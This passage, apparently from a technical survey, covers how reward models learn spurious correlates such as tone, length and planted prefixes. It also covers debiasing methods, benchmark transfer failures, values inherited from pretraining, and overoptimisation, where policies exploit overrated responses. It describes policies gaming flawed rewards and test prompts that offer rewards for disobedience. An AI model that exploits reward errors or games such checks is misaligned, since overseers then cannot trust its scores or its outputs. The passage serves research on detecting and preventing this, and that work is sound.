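The plain model did worse than random scoring on both tests, and much worse on the shoe reviews. CARD did better, but 60% is modest for a choice between two options. Separating the factors also explains less of the gain than it appears from the table. When Ng and colleagues trained a reward network on both lists together, its worst accuracy on the shoe reviews was already 55%. Most of the improvement over the plain model's 31% therefore came from something other than discarding the spurious list, perhaps from compressing the text. Discarding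 that list did clearly reduce a direct measure of concept bias, from 0.42 to 0.15.

A more basic difficulty is that the definition of "bias-free" can exclude accuracy itself. If accurate answers are usually the confident ones and developers use tone as the surrogate, accuracy is not statistically independent of the surrogate. It is then spurious by definition, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the method will keep it. Developers would need texts in which tone varies independently of accuracy, the lack of which was the original problem. They wouldn't need human judgements of these texts, though, because the encoder learns only from the text and the surrogate.

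Ng and colleagues also prove a result for developers who can't name the correlate but have several annotators, each of whom responds to some subset of the latent variables. The variables that all the annotators respond to can be identified if each annotator's reward is a linear function of the variables and the annotators are varied enough. For example, if one annotator responds to variables 1 to 4 and another to variables 3 to 5, the shared variables are 3 and 4. The shared variables match the causal ones if every annotator uses all the causal variables and no spurious variable influences every annotator. The last condition looks doubtful for tone. If confident phrasing sways all the annotators, the method can't distinguish it from something they value. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate.

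### Separating factors without naming them

Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming the spurious factor at all. Their method, CausalRM, starts from an ordinary reward model's representation h and adds several parts, which it trains together:

1. An encoder maps h to two lists, z_c and z_nc.
2. A linear read-out computes the score from z_c alone and learns from the comparisons in the usual way.
3. A penalty on the information in z_c encourages the encoder to drop whatever does not help to predict the choice.
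4. A decoder reconstructs h from both lists, so the encoder can't simply throw information away.
5. An adversary tries to predict the human choice from z_nc. The encoder receives the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed, so it learns to make that prediction fail.

The method needs only ordinary comparisons, but its objective doesn't distinguish causal features from other predictive ones. In the running example, tone predicts the choice in 95% of pairs, so the adversary would push tone out of z_nc. Because the decoder needs both lists to reconstruct h, tone would then tend to move into z_c, where the read-out can use it. Only the information penalty counteracts this. The encoder can drop tone if the model reads accuracy well, since tone then adds little to the prediction, but otherwise it may keep tone and drop accuracy.

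The test results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. If they added it independently to each response, the prefixed response was the chosen one in about 94% of the training pairs where only one response had the prefix, nearly the same as in the running example. In the test pairs, chosen and rejected responses each had a 30% chance of having the prefix.

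| Reward model | Accuracy with clean data | Accuracy with the prefix | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM, which uses a contrastive objective | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM, which uses an information penalty | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

If a model matched the standard model's clean accuracy but judged by the prefix alone whenever only one response had it, it would score about 62% on this test. The standard model scored slightly lower, so it seems to have relied on the prefix almost completely. InfoRM avoided most of the loss without any adversary, which suggests that the information penalty also accounts for much of CausalRM's robustness to the prefix. On four other dialogue benchmarks, the prefix lowered the standard model's score by 5.8 points on average and CausalRM's by 1.1.

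CausalRM was also somewhat more accurate without planted correlations, averaging 85.6% on mathematics benchmarks outside its training data, compared with 83.0% for the standard model. Its average score for preferred mathematical solutions barely varied with length, whereas the other models tended to give longer solutions lower scores.

Both remedies have had their strongest results on correlates that researchers inserted as fixed phrases or clean splits in the data. A prefix is easy to isolate because it is unrelated to the content of the answer, but Fein and colleagues found real sycophancy harder to isolate when they tried to remove it. A method's success with the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed with sycophancy in general.

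### What existing reward models respond to

Planted correlations show what can go wrong, but developers also want to know which features a finished reward model uses. In *SEAL* (August 2024), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues measured this by first having GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then regressed a small open reward model's scores on these labels, with a separate baseline for each prompt. A feature's coefficient, called its imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the others stay the same.

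Revel and colleagues compared the model before and after training on this dataset. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the model towards the intended concepts, but the model still clearly rewarded eloquence. After training, it still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that it had ranked correctly before.

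Some of the apparent errors in that 26% may come from noisy human choices, or from biases that the two language models share. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that both versions ranked against it, compared with 86% of the pairs that both ranked in line with it.

A regression on existing texts can mix up attributes that occur together. If eloquent answers also tend to be better organised, the coefficient for eloquence may include a reward for organisation. Rewriting a text to change one attribute is a more direct test. When Revel and colleagues used another language model to change the tone of a random 1% of the data while keeping the meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they tracked, only changes in positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. If the chosen text lost its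 positive tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) prompts a language model to rewrite text so that a particular attribute changes. For vagueness, the model writes one version that mentions many aspects of a topic without detail, and a concrete version of roughly the same length that goes deeper into one aspect. If the lengths weren't matched, a higher score for the vague version might only reflect a preference for long answers. For jargon, the model replaces technical terms with everyday language. These tests depend on the model changing only the intended attribute. Removing jargon may also remove precision, which can be a good reason for a higher score.

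Rewrites can also be used to find a reward model's weak points. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as a case where a reward model ranks a pair of responses correctly but reverses the order after a change that preserves the meaning. The researchers found the five words or word-pieces in each response that most affected its score, then had GPT-4o reword those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking flipped. This reversed between 28% and 64% of the initially correct rankings, across four reward models and two datasets.

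These figures do not measure how often an ordinary paraphrase changes a ranking, because the procedure searches for failures. The highest figures also come from a dataset of factual questions on which three of the four models had originally ranked only 14% to 28% of pairs correctly, so they cover only that small share of pairs. Some rewrites also change more than wording. In one, a gentle remark that someone seems to use alcohol to calm down becomes a breezier one that begins with "Wow", which a reader might reasonably like less.

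The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look inside the models for the cause of the reversals. They trained a small classifier to recognise pairs whose ranking had reversed after a rewrite. On a dataset about harmful requests, the classifier was right 92% to 95% of the time with autoencoder features, but only 51% to 56% with raw activations. They concluded that reversals come from a small set of brittle features, which are useful in training but shift sharply when the wording changes.

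Another explanation is that the classifier had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. The accuracy of one of the classifiers fell from 95% to 73% on paraphrases written by Claude. That is still well above chance, so the features carry some information about the reversals themselves.

The researchers also tried to repair the scores by adding a learned correction based on these features. On the same dataset, this restored the right order in 81% to 100% of the pairs reversed by stock phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", but in only 21% to 65% of those reversed by paraphrasing. Unlike the effect of a fixed phrase, which is concentrated in a few features, the effect of a paraphrase is spread over many small changes of wording.

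An unwanted factor is easier to correct for when it has its own feature. The score in Zhang and colleagues' reward model is a weighted sum of autoencoder features, so a developer can change a feature's weight. Changing the weights of a group of safety features shifted scores on the targeted data and had little effect elsewhere. Reweighting leaves the features themselves unchanged, so it can't separate accuracy from tone if a single feature responds to both.

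### Goal misgeneralisation

A policy can also learn a correlate when the reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Di Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles well, but it had learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin.

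The reward in CoinRun was never wrong, since an agent that missed the coin earned nothing. In the failures above, the reward model scores the bad answer too highly. These two faults need different tests and remedies, although Yang and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as another name for the same behaviour. If a policy gives a confident wrong answer, developers can run that answer through the reward model. A high score suggests that the reward model is at fault, and better comparisons may help. A low score means the reward model would have penalised the answer, and the policy learned something else from the situations it met in training.

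A perfect reward model would not prevent this. Suppose it scored every response purely on accuracy, but the policy was trained only on questions where its confident answers happened to be right. The policy could then learn to answer confidently, and do the same on questions where its answers would be wrong. The remedy would be to include such questions in the policy's training, so that the reward model could give the confident wrong answers low scores.

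## How reward models generalise in tests, and what they inherit from pretraining

A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, but it starts from a language model that has already learned from far more ordinary text. If it scores answers well on topics the comparisons never covered, it must be drawing on that earlier training. Tests show that reward models often score answers well on unfamiliar tasks, but they also suggest that pretraining affects which answers score highly in ways the people who supplied the comparisons didn't ask for.

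### Strong transfer, and the cases that undo it

Developers would like reward models to judge answers that people can't check, but nobody can test that directly. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this by analogy. They trained a reward model on one kind of task, tested it on another whose right answers they knew, and did this for 69 distribution shifts. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, an open model, with the usual scalar head and about 650 training pairs.

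Raw accuracy can mislead here. A model may do badly on Spanish instructions because it has seen little Spanish, even if it learned exactly the right thing from the comparisons. Clymer and colleagues therefore measured elicitation, the share of the achievable accuracy that a model reaches:

El = S / T.

S is the model's accuracy on the new task after training on the old one. T is the accuracy it reaches when it trains on the new task itself, or on a cleaned version if the data give the answer away. Guessing gives an S of 50%, so an elicitation of about 50% is usually no better than chance. A related measure, differential elicitation, first subtracts a baseline:

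DE = (S − Z) / T.

Z is the accuracy of a rule that involves no reward training. The rule picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one to which the original language model assigns the higher probability, averaged over word-pieces.

Many of the results were impressive. After training on Python programming instructions, LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Its elicitation was 87%, which puts T at about 97%. (An appendix gives the accuracy as 90% instead of 84%.) Training on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation on an invented variant of the language, and training on easy pattern puzzles gave 75% elicitation on hard ones.

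These shifts changed the subject, difficulty or format, but a response that followed the instruction usually still looked like an ordinary good answer. Clymer and colleagues also built cases where it didn't. In one simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Other prompts ask for a deliberately wrong answer, or pose a puzzle with a tempting and common mistake.

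| Training task | Test | Reward model's accuracy (S) | Accuracy of picking the likelier text (Z) | Accuracy after training on the test task (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ignoring offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Python | Questions with a request for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Python | Questions about common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% | 100% |
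| Pattern puzzles | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoiding sycophancy | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The last column shows that the model could tell right responses from wrong ones after suitable training. The model trained on US history reliably gave the helpful answer a higher score when the instruction asked for an unhelpful one. Its accuracy of 12% is far below chance, so a failure to understand the requests can't be the whole explanation. Python training had worked well for history questions, but it left the model below chance when a prompt asked for a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned features that usually accompany following instructions, rather than learning to evaluate whether a response follows them.

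Some of these failures were easy to fix. For most of the shifts tested, including just six examples of the new task among the 650 training pairs completely changed the result. Length was an exception. In one training set, the better answer was always the shorter one, and in the matching test it was always the longer one. The model kept favouring short answers even when 10% of its training examples came from the test task.

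### Why the models favoured likely text

Reward models did best on shifts where the more likely response, meaning the one that more closely resembled internet text, was also the right one. Across the shifts, the correlation between S and Z was 0.7. The reward model picked the more likely response on 70% of test examples and the right response on only 66%.

This is odd, because a reward model has no built-in reason to favour likely text. Its scalar head starts with random weights, and training on reversed labels would simply reverse the scores. Clymer and colleagues considered three explanations:

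- **Ability.** The likelier response might be right mainly on tasks that the model is good at. But T was close to 100% for most shifts, and it barely correlated with S.
- **A correlate in the training data.** The likelier response was the right one in 78% of training pairs for the ordinary shifts and 67% for the crafted ones, so the model could have learned likelihood as a shortcut. If so, it should have relied on likelihood more after training on data where the shortcut worked better. That relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. When the researchers added training sets in which the likelier response was usually wrong, the link between S and Z vanished, but it did not reverse.
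- **Salience.** Features that are common in pretraining data, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, may be easier for a small amount of training to pick up. The model would then favour likely text because it favours features that are common in such text.

Clymer and colleagues lean towards salience but call their evidence weak. Salience would explain why the failures look so human, since internet text is full of agreeable people and popular mistakes. It would also mean that the toy example of accuracy and tone leaves out the fact that some features are much easier for a real network to use than others.

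Accuracy on the ordinary shifts improved as reward models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, but average accuracy on the crafted shifts did not. The larger models also shared more of their mistakes with the rule that picks the more likely text.

Methods that work directly with representations helped a little. One of them, mass mean shift, takes the difference between average activations for good and bad responses, as in the hedging probe, and scores new responses by how well they line up with it. On the 15 shifts that Clymer and colleagues chose as a hard benchmark, its differential elicitation averaged 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and a rough ceiling of 48%. More than half of its advantage over fine-tuning came from the shift between short and long answers, where random guessing would have done almost as well. On 6 of the 15 shifts, mass mean shift was close to chance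 or below it, so the direction it found often had little to do with following instructions.

These 2023 tests used small, clean datasets, many partly or wholly written by ChatGPT. They are better evidence of how transfer can mislead than of how often today's reward models fail. A developer who had tested only on the ordinary shifts would have seen a model that seemed to have learned instruction-following in general.

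### What newer benchmarks add

Most developers compare reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark and leaderboard (a second version came out in 2025). It measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher, in categories such as chat, safety and reasoning. A newer test, RM-Bench, also varies style. The correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in its easy comparisons, matches it in style in the normal ones, and is less elaborate in the hard ones. A model that judges only substance should do equally well on all three.

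*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both benchmarks for a range of models from 2024 and 2025. Some have a scalar head, and others are generative, meaning they write their verdict as text.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B trained on GPT-4o's choices | Scalar | 70.3% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
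| Eurus-RM-7B | Scalar | 81.6% | 87.2% | 70.2% | 40.2% |
| GRAM-LLaMA3.2-3B | Generative reward model | 83.6% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 40.0% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Judge trained to reason first | 75.2% | 73.2% | 66.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | General model prompted to judge | 83.9% | 83.6% | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model prompted to judge | 84.2% | 73.8% | 63.4% | 45.9% |

The first model, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, has the best score in the table on easy comparisons but picks the right answer in only 13.6% of hard ones. Its training pairs came from several language models, so the two responses in a pair often differed in length and format as well as quality. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on the source dataset's own pairs, its hard score rose to 43.2%. Their own method, which has GPT-4o improve a rejected response with as few edits as possible, raised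 the score to 32.2% without those pairs. The choice of pairs matters a great deal, as it did in the experiments with planted correlations.

Written verdicts don't remove the problem either. The reasoning judge has the smallest gap between easy and hard comparisons, but it gets only about 55% of the hard ones right. The models also differ in size and training, so the table can't show how much the reasoning helped, and more recent judges may well do better. RewardBench scores reveal little of this weakness, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest average there but is below chance on the hard comparisons.

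In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark called MRMBench, which fits probes to a frozen reward model's representation, h, to predict how people rated a response for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The best reward model tested averaged 79.6% on the version with two grades per quality, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. No model ranked high on all six qualities.

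As with any probe, high accuracy doesn't show that the score uses the information, and in some cases it may not even show that h contains it. For five of the 16 models, accuracy on complexity was exactly 90.9%, as it would be if their classifiers always gave the most common label.

Still, benchmark scores tracked policy performance when Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. The better a reward model scored on a quality, the more often its policy won on a related test, with correlations above 0.8 for all six qualities. This may be partly because more data improves everything at once.

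They also used h to estimate when a score is reliable. They grouped the representations of known responses into clusters and, while training a policy, ignored the score of any new response that was too far from every cluster. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 57.4% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of responses at random. Distance from known responses therefore seems to help indicate whether the reward model is still reliable.

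### Scoring every possible one-word answer

All of these benchmarks depend on somebody choosing which responses to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided that choice by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word, and the vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens in models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Google's Gemma 2. The highest-scoring token is called optimal and the lowest-scoring pessimal.

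Two of the reward models came from the same developer and had the same preference data, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to violent words and slurs. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that people rejected, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves. If so, the models learned a harmful correlation from the comparison data.

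Another pattern that points to pretraining is that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, although a word's frequency has nothing to do with whether it names something great. This is partly because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for this question, and in eight when they asked for the worst thing ever.

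The evidence that the choice of base model mattered was only suggestive. The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. Its contribution was small and no longer clearly significant once the analysis also included the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard.

### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested the difference between love and freedom more systematically. The researchers used a dictionary in which psychologists have sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about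 the worst, and had ten leading reward models score the dictionary's nouns as answers. They didn't search the whole vocabulary this time, because every word needs a separate run of the model.

When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This means the models aren't just giving high scores to familiar words. A Llama-based model, for example, scores "success" relatively high as the best thing and relatively low as the worst.

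The differences had effect sizes between 0.40 and 0.43, measured as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread around them. The two families therefore overlap a great deal. If both distributions are bell curves, a d of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The contrast was sharper at the top of the rankings, which matters most for a policy that seeks high scores. On average, the ten best tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model. Even the Llama-based models therefore put more communion than agency words at the top.

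Results were less clear for a dictionary of moral terms. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as the best thing, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These differences were expected to reverse for the worst thing, but only the one for care did. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher as both best and worst, so familiarity with the words may explain those differences.

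### The implicit reward between two models

The ten reward models also differ in size, developer and training data, so comparing them can't show where the difference comes from. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models before any reward training. They took 82 nouns from the dictionary and measured the log-probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each as an answer. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

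They then asked what kind of reward would turn one of these language models into the other. Recall that the ideal policy is the base model reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[policy(y | x) / base(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it can be ignored. The formula doesn't require that anyone actually trained the policy from the base model. Any two language models will do, provided that each gives some probability to every response the other could produce. Putting Gemma in the place of the base model and Llama in the place of the policy gives the implicit reward between them:

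r(x, y) = β · log[Llama(y | x) / Gemma(y | x)] + c(x).

A response scores highly on this reward if Llama assigns it a much higher probability than Gemma does. Training Gemma on this reward with a KL penalty would, ideally, produce Llama.

Used directly, the formula gives too much importance to responses that neither model would ever write. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%. The log-ratio is ln 4, or 1.4. Now suppose Gemma gives some stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a million. Its log-ratio is 13.8, so the symbol looks far more rewarding than "Freedom". To correct for this, Christian and colleagues multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for Gemma and q for Llama:

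score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

"Freedom" now scores 0.35 and the symbol 0.000007. The weighted score is no longer the reward from the derivation, but it identifies the differences a user could notice. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the score identified those words.

For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between the two words mostly grew with model size.

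A pretrained language model predicts text, so a high probability for "Love" is only a prediction that the word will appear there. That prediction becomes something like a value when a reward model built on the same network gives the word a high score. The matching patterns make inheritance likely, but training reward models that differ only in the pretrained model they start from gives stronger evidence.

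### How long the difference lasts in training

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary with the original "greatest thing ever" question. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stabilised without closing.

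The words whose scores changed most show the two models becoming more alike. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "decision".

More data reduced the differences between reward models in some cases. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, roughly 100,000 were enough to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. The choice of dataset made little difference. But a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others remained even with the most data. With the 77,000 comparisons, that gap seemed, if anything, to widen during training.

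The researchers also examined Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and still found a striking gap between the two. However, that team had used a regulariser, an extra training term that keeps the network able to write text as well as score it, and this may have preserved the gap. Nobody has yet tested the regulariser separately. Zhou and colleagues use a similar term because they expect it to protect the language knowledge a reward model needs to generalise. If both groups are right, the same technique could protect both useful concepts and unwanted preferences.

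### Why the comparisons don't remove it

Christian and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates value biases that preference training cannot readily overcome, because pretraining uses so much more data. Their results also fit a less pessimistic explanation. Ordinary preference datasets probably contain few pairs of answers that differ only in that one favours freedom and the other favours love. If so, the comparisons provide little information about how to rank the two values, and each reward model keeps whatever ranking it started with. Training also responds mainly to pairs that a model gets wrong, so once the model ranks most pairs correctly, further training does little to change how it ranks love and freedom. That could explain why the gap stabilised so early.

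On this second reading, a small number of well-chosen comparisons should reduce the difference between reward models more than 100,000 general ones. The six added examples in the experiments by Clymer and colleagues are encouraging, although the preference for short answers shows that some habits persist despite much larger corrections. A direct test would be to add a few hundred comparisons between agency and communion answers and see whether reward models with different starting points converge. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a network through a limited set of added weights, and full fine-tuning might reduce the difference more.

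Either way, the influence of pretraining is partly useful. About 650 pairs of Python answers cannot teach a model US history, so LLaMA-30B must already have been able to tell good history answers from bad ones. Reward training attached a score to distinctions that the network could already make. But the network could also make many other distinctions, and the comparisons left it unclear which one the score should depend on. A base model that had learned less would have had fewer unwanted preferences to pass on, but it would also have judged history answers less well.

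### From single words to whole responses

An obvious weakness of the studies of optimal tokens is that people rarely want one-word answers. Reward models learn mostly from much longer responses, so a single word is an unfamiliar kind of input, and some of the rankings seem to reflect this. One Gemma-based model scored "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun answers the question, and gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012.

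In 2025, Christian and colleagues tried to extend the search to longer answers. Scoring every possible sequence would take far too long, so they started from a string of tokens and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise or lower the score. The best strings for "What is the best thing ever?" were mostly ungrammatical jumbles, though one contained "authentic Love". Their later paper cites these results as preliminary evidence that the single-word findings also hold for longer answers. This is weak evidence, because they reported the search for only one small Gemma-based model and couldn't compare it with a Llama-based one, and because the strings are nothing like what a person or a chat model would write.

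The score of a full response also depends on its accuracy, relevance, structure and tone. A mild preference for communion might have a negligible effect beside these, or it might decide between two otherwise equally good answers. The cleanest test would have reward models with the same training data but different base models score pairs of equally good essays, one praising independence and the other praising close relationships. Neither study did this. The results so far are good evidence that reward models inherit something from pretraining, but they provide little evidence of how much it changes the scores of ordinary responses.

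The 2025 study also compared the ten reward models with people, using items that were often longer than one word. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 volunteers had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics when asked "Which do you rank higher?" The researchers ranked the topics by these votes and by each model's scores, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between a model and the volunteers was 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of topic pairs the same way. The average between two models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

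Out of more than 7,000 topics, the volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

The volunteers were not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a vaguer question than the models did, so a low correlation with their ranking doesn't measure how wrong a reward model is. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the volunteers, so both families share much of what makes them differ from these people. Averaging the scores of a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model might reduce the tilt towards agency or communion, but it would not remove the shared differences.

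## What optimising a policy does to a reward model's accuracy

Benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses. When developers train a policy on the reward model's scores, the policy's responses drift away from the ones people compared, so the training itself causes a distribution shift. Training also favours responses that the reward model overrates, because the policy learns to write whatever scores highly, whether or not it is good. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the responses a trained policy writes.

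### Choosing the best of n responses

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to a prompt and developers keep the one with the highest score. This involves no training, so the effect of selection is easy to calculate.

Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time. Among responses with a given score, true quality averages half that score, so on average half of a high score is error.

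Now suppose one response in 1,000 also has a defect that makes it worth −3, but the reward model scores it 8. Such responses appear in 0.2% of random pairs, so accuracy on held-out pairs still rounds to 75%.

| n | Average score of the chosen response, ordinary errors only | Its true quality, ordinary errors only | Its true quality with the rare defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
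| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.1 |

With ordinary errors, selecting from more responses always improves quality, though only by half as much as it raises the scores. With the rare defect, quality rises and then collapses, because a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one defective response, which then gets the highest score and is selected. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that are wrong about different groups of responses and reaches a similar conclusion. If a reward model misjudges the best responses, the policy looks acceptable while it stays close to the base model but gets much worse as it moves away. Ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide training well.

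### Low error and high regret

The same point holds more generally. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy. Let ε be the reward model's average error on its training data. Suppose neither the trained policy nor the best policy makes any response more than C times as likely as it was in that data. The reward model then overrates the trained policy by at most Cε and underrates the best one by at most Cε. If the trained policy gets the highest possible score from the reward model, its regret is at most 2Cε.

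A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, provided the data cover everything that either policy might write. If every possible response made up at least one in 1,000 of the training examples, C could not exceed 1,000, and an average error of 0.00005 would keep regret below 0.1. But there are so many possible texts that most have almost no chance of appearing in the data, so no achievable error is low enough to guarantee low regret.

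Without a limit on C, no average error above zero guarantees low regret. For example, suppose a reward model gives a score of 2 to a response that is worth 0 and makes up a fraction ε/2 of the data, and scores every other response correctly. Its average error is ε. If the best response is worth 1, a policy that maximises the score always produces the bad response, so its regret is 1. The same problem arises when error is measured on comparisons, because such a rare response appears in very few pairs.

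The KL penalty limits this damage without removing its cause. When β is small, the ideal policy can still favour a response that the base model almost never writes, such as the earlier example written once in 10,000 tries. Roughly, the penalty holds back a response with base probability q as long as its advantage in score is below β · ln(1/q). Rarer responses are therefore held back more strongly, but the reward model may also make larger errors on them. The penalty is the same for a rare excellent response as for a rare overrated one, so a β high enough to block every mistake would also block much of the improvement.

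A good correlation between reward and quality under the base model doesn't guarantee that optimising the policy for reward will improve quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, where the worst has the highest reward but a base probability of only 2%. Because the worst output is so rare, reward and quality still correlate positively across the base model's outputs.

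The penalty also measures distance from the base model rather than from the comparison data. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training distribution, but in that paper's setup the starting policy wrote the compared responses. If other models wrote them, a policy can stay close to its base and still produce text unlike anything in the comparisons.

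### The overoptimisation curves

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and treated its scores as true quality. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on preference labels from the gold model, then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

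With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. They called this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · ln d)

Here a reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's flaws then reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, all the improvement is gone. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it would reach the peak at an n of about 1,400. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

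Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to ordinary noise, as in the third column of the table above. They think the eventual fall in gold scores comes mainly from responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

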